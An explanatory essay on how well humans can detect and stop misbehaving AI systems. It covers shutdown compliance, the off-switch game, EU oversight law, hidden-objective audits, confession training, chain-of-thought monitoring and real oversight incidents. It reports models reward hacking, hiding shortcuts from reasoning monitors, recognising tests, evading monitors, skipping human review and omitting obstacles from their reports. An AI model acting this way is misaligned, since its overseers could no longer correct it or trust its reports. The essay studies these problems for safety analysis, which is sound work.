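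The first step of the argument requires the human to be vigilant. Carey and Everitt note that after even one lapse, the person could, in some circumstances, be harmed by having failed to control the AI. They describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of an AI and a particular human, and acknowledge that the constant supervision it requires may be impractical.

The definition also requires the AI to do more than not resist, because it must behave in a way that ensures the person's vigilance. Carey and Everitt suggest several methods that might help, such as training an agent to explain the consequences of its plans or having AI advisers debate a plan's merits. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, might detect lies. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short, since the proof requires vigilance with certainty.

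A vigilant manager can still miss problems. Suppose the payment agent saves one unit of money in a normal week but loses 50 units in 1% of weeks, without warning. Its expected value is 0.99 − 0.5, or 0.49 per week. If stopping it is worth zero, a vigilant manager lets it continue and catches none of the bad weeks. The guarantee still holds because it concerns the average.

If 3% of weeks are bad, the expected value of letting the agent run is −0.53, and a vigilant manager has to request a shutdown every week. A manager who wrongly believes that the figure is 1% will let the agent run. People can therefore be vigilant about problems they cannot see individually, but only if they have a good idea of how common and serious those problems are. With better information, they could stop the agent in just the bad weeks.

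The definition of obedience also helps show how much a good compliance record proves. In a weaker version, the AI has to obey only the requests people actually make, so an AI that nobody has ever asked to stop passes automatically. The full version concerns what the AI would do if asked, so a company with no shutdown requests on record needs other evidence, such as drills.

### Credit for problems that nobody sees

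Under the general rule for detection and response, N(1 − c·r) of N serious problems a year go uncontrolled, where c is the share that people or monitors detect in time and r is the share of responses that succeed. The table applies this rule to the payment agent's ten problems.

| Detection rate, c | No response works, r = 0 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 | Every response works, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
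| 0.9 | 10 | 1.90 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.50 | 5.05 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.10 | 9.01 | 9.00 |

A company that has measured 99% compliance and assumes a detection rate of 0.9 expects about 1.1 uncontrolled problems a year. If the true detection rate is 0.5, there are about five, even though the agent obeys just as reliably. Making it obey every time would then prevent only one more problem in 20 years, because non-resistance is not a safeguard against problems that nobody sees.

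Non-resistance is still valuable, since shutdown and correction prevent 4.95 problems a year even at a detection rate of 0.5. Compliance may also become scarcer than detection. If monitors caught 90% of problems but the agent obeyed only 10% of the time, 9.1 problems a year would remain. Soares and colleagues worry about low compliance because they expect capable agents to resist by default.

The formula also treats each problem as a single event that people either prevent or do not, but many problems continue until somebody stops them. Suppose the agent begins sending $1,000 a day to the wrong account, and an audit discovers this after 30 days. The company has lost $30,000, but an agent that refused to stop could cost it another $335,000 by the end of the year. Non-resistance therefore has value even for problems that nobody has seen yet. It has much less value when the harm is complete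 at once, as when an agent publishes the suppliers' bank details.

Like the emergency stop on a machine, a right to shut down an AI can be worth having even if it is not given full credit for reducing risk. A company can insist on that right without lowering its risk estimate at all.

Scheduled replacement is a more direct exception to the claim, because it needs no diagnosis. If the company resets the agent every three months, a hidden fault that arose during use, such as a false entry in the agent's stored notes, lasts six weeks on average, compared with six months under a yearly reset. An agent that obstructed the reset would remove this benefit, so here non-resistance does count as a safeguard against problems nobody has seen. However, a reset does not remove a fault that arose in training, and a new model may have the same fault if its developers used similar data and methods.

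The company could also let the agent's bank access expire every Friday unless a manager renews it, much like a valve that closes when it loses power. This protects the company if the managers are absent or have lost contact with the agent, but not if they renew the access without checking on the agent.

### Agents that report their own faults

An agent that goes beyond non-resistance can raise the detection rate. It often has information that auditors lack, such as which invoices it was unsure about. The difficulty is that the cause of the misbehaviour may also prevent the report. Suppose that six of the ten problems are honest mistakes and four involve deliberate concealment:

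| Kind of problem | Number a year | Monitors and audits detect | The agent reports | At least one of them does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 6 | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Deliberate concealment | 4 | 20% | 0% | 20% |

Monitors and audits detect half of all problems, and the agent reports 54%. If these rates were independent, the combined detection rate would be 77%, leaving about 2.4 uncontrolled problems a year at 99% compliance. The actual combined rate is 66%, which leaves about 3.4. The reports still help, because without them there would be five. But nearly all of the remaining problems involve concealment, which is probably the kind the company most wants to know about.

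How quickly a fault develops may also matter. If an agent's goals drift slowly, there may be a period when it can recognise the change and still wants to report it. If the change is abrupt, or the agent understands its goals better only after it has stopped wanting help, there may be no such period. An instruction to report faults would then work in every early test and fail later.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask, and a human who chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. Oversight takes effect only if the agent asks and the human oversees, so the arrangement depends on the agent's willingness to ask. If the agent asks before 90% of dangerous steps and the human is ready to oversee at 80% of those, at most 72% of dangerous steps come under review. If the agent stops asking, none do, however attentive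 the human is.

Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or too expensive, and they state that safety then relies on corrigibility. They are mainly concerned about people losing control without any rebellion by the AI, because those people trust it too much or it makes too many decisions to review.

The experiments suggest that agents can learn when to ask. In a simple simulated world where the agent's original route crossed lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava, the simulated human learned to oversee there, and together they avoided every violation. In a more realistic test with software tools, two language models played the agent and the human, and training reduced safety violations. But the theory behind the method uses a reward that penalises violations, so designers need a way to recognise a violation during training.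 The results are therefore better evidence about known dangers than about problems nobody has thought of.

### How an information gap can weaken deference

The calculations above treat the detection rate and the response rate as independent. They may not be, because an AI that knows more than its overseers can have a reason not to wait for their decision.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study an AI with exactly the same goals as the human. It can act at once, shut itself down, or wait while the human decides whether to allow the action. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' earlier version of the game, a rational human knew everything relevant that the AI knew, and the AI never had an incentive to avoid shutdown. Garber and colleagues gave the two players different information.

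In one example, the human wants to delete some files. The computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The AI has obtained code that is either legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

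| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens to the files) | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. The human refuses on version 1.0, where allowing it would be worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it would be worth +2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1.

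The pair can do better if the AI runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code. The human then knows that any request concerns modern code, and lets it run only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest available. An AI that maximises the shared payoff therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though it has no selfish goal and the human is perfectly rational.

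If the human could also see the type of code, the pair could run it only in the two compatible cases, for a payoff of 2, and the AI could always wait without losing anything. Because the human can't see it in this example, requiring the AI to always wait lowers the payoff by 3/4 per task. A designer may still decide to require it. Garber and colleagues note that the payoff in such a model may not capture everything people care about, so a policy that maximises it is not necessarily desirable.

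Closing only part of the information gap between the human and the AI can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, the AI always waits for the human if the human can see only the first digit of the version number, and their shared payoff is 1. If the human sees the whole number, the best policy is for the AI to run one type of code without asking, and the payoff rises to 4/3.

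These are small constructed examples with a single round and no penalty for asking, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often anything similar happens in practice. Still, the examples are a reason not to measure compliance only in drills where both the overseers and the AI know that a shutdown is right. Suppose the payment agent complies 99% of the time in such drills but 80% of the time when it knows something that staff do not. With a detection rate of 0.5, six problems a year would remain instead of five.

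### Where the analogy fails

A misbehaviour rate for an AI system is much less stable than a failure rate for a sensor. If 1,000 sensors wear out independently, their average failure rate over many years is a good guide to next year's. A thousand copies of the payment agent share the same training, so one new style of forged invoice might fool all of them on the same day. An update, a new task or a change in the invoices can also alter the rate suddenly. Ten problems last year may therefore be poor evidence of how many to expect next year. Engineers have the same difficulty with systematic faults in ordinary software.

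Another difference is that an AI may hide its faults. A valve is no more likely to seize when technicians look away, but a capable agent might learn what its monitor misses, as a forger studies which invoices pass. Soares and colleagues argue that even a penalty for deception would not solve this, because an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would look for ways to influence their beliefs that fall outside the definition of deception. They compare adding such penalties to putting a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread instead of fixing the heating coil.

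The argument assumes an agent that consistently maximises a utility function, so it may not apply to every present or future system. But it undermines an important assumption behind diagnostic coverage, that improving a test does not change the faults. If monitors catch 90% of the problems in this year's records and the agent or the forger adapts to the monitors, they could catch a much smaller share next year. The records might not show the decline, because they contain mostly the problems that somebody found.

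Stopping an AI system may also fail to make it safe. Soares and colleagues describe an agent constructing a building when it receives a shutdown signal. Halting all heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the unfinished work would require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days. Carey and Everitt add the case of an AI running an electricity network, and point out that a shutdown may achieve little if the system has passed its work to other agents. They think a shutdown should ideally end the AI's influence on the world and return control to people responsibly.

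The payment agent therefore needs a defined safe state, as a machine does, and r should count only the stops that leave the company in an acceptable condition. If the agent obeys 99% of the time but one stop in ten interrupts the payroll and causes serious harm, r is about 0.89. An AI can also make itself so indispensable that a vigilant person no longer wants to stop it. Carey and Everitt included caution in their definition to rule this out.

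### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require both detection and response for many AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the AI Act's provision on human oversight, applies to systems that the law classifies as high-risk. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

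- understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor it, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

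The duties on monitoring, automation bias and interpretation concern detection, and the others concern the response. A provider that supplied only a stop button would therefore not comply. But Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate" and sets no minimum detection rate. It also does not expressly require periodic tests of the stop button or the monitoring tools, so it has no direct equivalent of the latent fault metric.

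For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This adds redundancy to detection. If each person misses 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss 1%. The true figure is probably higher, because they will often look at the same poor photograph.

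Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. AI requirements for machinery will instead come through the machinery regulation. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

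The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026. They published a standard on quality management for AI providers in October 2026, but the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development. Providers therefore still have no harmonised standard for showing that overseers can detect anomalies well enough.

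## How often overseers detect problems in AI systems

Without a standard for detection, the evidence has to come from AI developers and the researchers who study their models. They have measured detection in several ways. A designer could use one of their figures like diagnostic coverage only if it met four conditions:

- The problems in the test represent the ones that occur in use, weighted by frequency.
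- The denominator includes the problems that everyone missed.
- Detection comes early enough to prevent the harm.
- The check does not fail for the same reason as the system it checks, or for the same reason as the other checks.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three ways to measure how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intended: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which investigators search for problems. Audits come closest to fault injection in engineering, because researchers can plant a problem and see which investigators find it.

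### Audits of planted problems

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, even where this made its answers worse for users. They used invented documents to teach the model that reward models have certain odd biases, then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to conceal the goal when asked.

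Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three could examine its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and all three identified the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with it, as a customer would, and did not identify the goal.

Three successes out of three show with 95% confidence only that such teams succeed at least 37% of the time, so they do not establish complete coverage. That bound applies to a single planted goal, since every team examined the same model. The result is better evidence about the effect of access. A company that lets outside auditors only send messages to a model should not assume that they would find what its own staff could.

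Expert teams are too expensive to examine every version of every model for three days, so researchers have tried to automate the work. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the same model to an AI agent that investigates other models. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. If attempts were independent and one success were enough, just four attempts would have a 43% chance of finding the goal. So repeated investigations probably tend to miss the same things, or pooling does not always identify the right answer.

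A larger set of planted problems gives a better denominator for the detection rate. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An automated investigator had more success with models taught the behaviour through invented documents than with those taught it through example conversations. Stronger training against admitting the behaviour made it harder to find. Some tools that did well when tested alone did not help the investigator, much as a good sensor adds little if the logic unit cannot use its signal.

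These results make it doubtful that any detection rate for planted problems would hold for natural ones. If the rate depends on how researchers planted the behaviour, it could also differ for behaviour that nobody planted. A planted goal may leave unusually clear traces, such as the invented documents in the training data, whereas a natural one might come from millions of ordinary training examples, none of them suspicious. And people in an audit game expect to find something, while an auditor who has examined 50 problem-free models may stop looking too soon.

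Tests with planted behaviours could also underestimate how often overseers detect natural problems. Researchers deliberately train planted behaviours to be hard to find, and many natural problems are probably less well hidden. Without a list of natural problems and their frequencies, nobody can say which effect is larger.

Planted problems are still useful for checking whether an audit works. If auditors used to find eight out of ten planted behaviours and now find three, something has gone wrong with the audit, even if neither number measures its coverage of natural problems.

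### Models that confess

A model's own report could reveal problems that an outside auditor would miss. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a "confession" that listed its instructions and whether it had followed them. To remove the incentive to hide mistakes, they rewarded the model for confessing honestly and did not reduce the reward for its main answer when it admitted a violation.

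On average across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. It is tempting to read this as a detection rate of 95.6%, but the denominator includes the cases in which the model did nothing wrong. The share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often there was a violation:

| Cases with a violation | Violations not confessed, if 4.4% of all cases are unconfessed violations |
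|---|---|
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 9% |

The model confessed to at least half of its violations in 11 of the 12 tests. This share is the relevant figure for diagnostic coverage.

OpenAI attributed most of the failures to confusion, in which the model did not detect that it had broken an instruction. This suggests that most of the failures in these tests were not deliberate concealment, but it also means that the confession and the original answer can fail for the same reason. The training has a related weakness, because it relies on a grader to judge whether each confession is honest. If the grader also misses a violation, the training may reward the model for denying it.

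Timing also limits how much a confession can count as a safeguard. The confession comes after the answer, so it can prevent a wrong payment only if the company delays payments until it has read the confession.

OpenAI's later results show that a newer model is not necessarily better at reporting problems. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user may then receive a finished-looking analysis without learning that the model could not open half the data.

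OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. A company that uses the models in another product would need similar instructions and a way to check that they are still in place. Deleting the instructions during an update would create a kind of latent fault, because the reports would become less complete and nothing else would change.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

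Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Monitors that read it may find evidence that the answer does not contain. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that could read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the model's actions.

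Those figures have a clear denominator, but it covers only a few kinds of cheating that the researchers already knew about. Other problems leave much less evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to exam questions and identified the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

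One likely reason for the difference is that the model had to plan to cheat on a hard programming task, while following a hint takes little thought. Reading the model's reasoning may therefore give high coverage of elaborate misbehaviour and low coverage of simple misbehaviour, and average coverage would depend on which kind is more common in use.

Training can also make this diagnostic worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over this run, which was small and not part of any production model.

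Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also became 26% more common. If these signs are a fair measure of how often it took shortcuts, the change for every 100 shortcuts at the start was as follows:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who tracked only those words would have thought the model was improving.

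This is close to what engineers mean by a degraded diagnostic. If the monitor could find only the shortcuts that the model mentioned, its coverage fell from at most 89% to at most 64%, without triggering any alarm. Google could measure the decline because it could also recognise shortcuts by examining the solutions themselves. Both percentages are shares of the shortcuts found that way, so they leave out any that this second method missed.

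The evidence that the penalty caused the decline is fairly good for a single experiment. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The size of the effect could differ in other models, so 36.4% is not a reliable figure for other safety cases. Dragan and Popa use the result to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such a rule protects the diagnostic only if developers also check for accidental violations like the one here.

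A model that can control its written reasoning could leave out what a monitor needs. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this ability than any current model. Outsiders did not know this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures the ability did not exist yet.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and similar models could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. The finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, and the risk seemed mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than an earlier model to break security and safety restrictions. The evasion tests are informative about the worst case, but they do not give a rate for ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to evade anything and how often it would try is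 unknown.

### Tests that the model recognises

Most of the figures above come from tests, so they are less useful if a model can distinguish tests from real work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing that it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

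A model's ability to recognise tests makes the results misleading if it behaves differently in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks it takes to be real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the developer measures a misbehaviour rate of 1.8%. If its successor recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 1.2%. The successor looks a third safer, although both models misbehave in 5% of real tasks.

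The engineers' formulas have no term for this. The closest equivalent is a test that changes the condition of the equipment, as the test of the high-level switch at Buncefield did. Monitoring real use is one partial remedy, but the denominator is then unknown again.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised the same concern in a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment tests, which could be less likely to reveal a problem if the model recognises them.

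### Incidents that went unnoticed

Records of real use avoid some of these difficulties. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

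Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on July 30, 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not noticed them until events at OpenAI prompted a review. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that had internet access. Anthropic came across this set in August, while assembling material for METR, and found the fourth incident there, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

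The first search therefore found three of four known incidents, or 75%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. The cause of the miss is more informative than the percentage. Anthropic had left the relevant transcripts out of the search, so a better method for judging each transcript would not have helped. Similarly, the manufacturer's list of faults left out the clogged pipe on the vessel's pressure sensor.

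Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four incidents is a useful check on the method, much like finding four planted faults. If the four are typical, this result alone shows with 95% confidence only that the search detects at least 47% of such incidents. They may not be typical, because the same evaluation partner built all the tests in which they occurred. An incident that left no sign of internet access would not have reached the second pass. Claude also reviewed the transcripts of other Claude models, so the reviewer and the models under review may have shared some blind spots.

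A monitor can also be switched off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had disabled a filter for dangerous biological content in contractors' conversations with Claude. The setting also turned off logging, so reviewers received no record of what the filter would have flagged.

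This is a clear example of a latent fault, because an empty log looked the same as a month with nothing to flag. When Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent in the affected period, it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic would have found the fault much sooner if it had regularly used a contractor's account to send a harmless test message that the filter should always flag. Even a high detection rate in laboratory tests would not have ruled out this fault.

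Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, since the incidents, the company has extended its offline monitoring, which examines records after the fact, to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, the kind of mistake that disabled the filter. The monitoring should improve detection, but it comes too late to prevent harm that is done all at once.

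### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers also make claims about overall risk, and these show how much credit they give to detection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. One example would be a model that sabotages safety research or copies itself out of the company's control. As Mowshowitz summarises the argument, Anthropic separates misalignment that it knows about from misalignment that it does not. It divides the unknown part again, into misalignment that appears in many situations ("pervasive") and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It then breaks down the risk from each into three factors:

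risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards do not prevent

The last factor corresponds to 1 − c·r in the general rule for detection and response. Anthropic describes it in words, calling harm from known misalignment "likely to be mitigated" and harm from unknown pervasive misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

Mowshowitz accepts the breakdown as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the factors. He also disputes the claim about unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists, it has already escaped detection, so the safeguards are unlikely to have dealt with it. For example, suppose tests before release catch 90% of serious problems and monitoring catches 80% of problems in general. If the two were independent, 2% would escape both. But if monitoring catches only 20% of the problems that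 got past the tests, 8% escape both.

Anthropic has a stronger argument for problems that require many steps. To do serious damage deliberately, a model would probably have to think about it repeatedly, and a monitor needs to catch it only once. If each of 300 steps had an independent 1% chance of giving the model away, the chance of catching it at least once would be about 95%. But if the monitor cannot recognise that kind of behaviour, all 300 steps go unnoticed. If this were true for half of the possible kinds, the average chance of detection would be about 48%. Mowshowitz adds that warning signs may not stand out from the milder misbehaviour Anthropic already sees and tolerates.

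In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, but for different reasons. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

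The doubt about the methods matters even though both sides agree that the risk is low. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the company's methods give a "low" result in 95% of cases where the risk is low. If they also give that result in 60% of cases where the risk is high, a "low" result reduces the outsider's estimate only to 14%. If they give it in just 5% of those cases, the estimate falls to about 1%. The value of a "low" result therefore depends on how often the methods detect high risk, which nobody has measured.

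METR's review is limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during that process. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced an arrangement that gives independent evaluators more access to information.

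Anthropic's position is more cautious than its "low" risk rating may suggest. According to Mowshowitz, its separate claims implied a "very low" risk, and it chose "low" because of the remaining uncertainty. Anthropic also lists ways the assessment could be wrong: models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, recognise tests more often than it believes, or have context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find than it expects. Its wider monitoring addresses part of METR's criticism, although Anthropic announced the monitoring before METR's review appeared and did not present it as a reply.

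In functional safety terms, METR's assessment relies mostly on a low rate of dangerous demands and little on the protection. That can be a sound basis for judging today's models, but it does not carry over to more capable ones. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.
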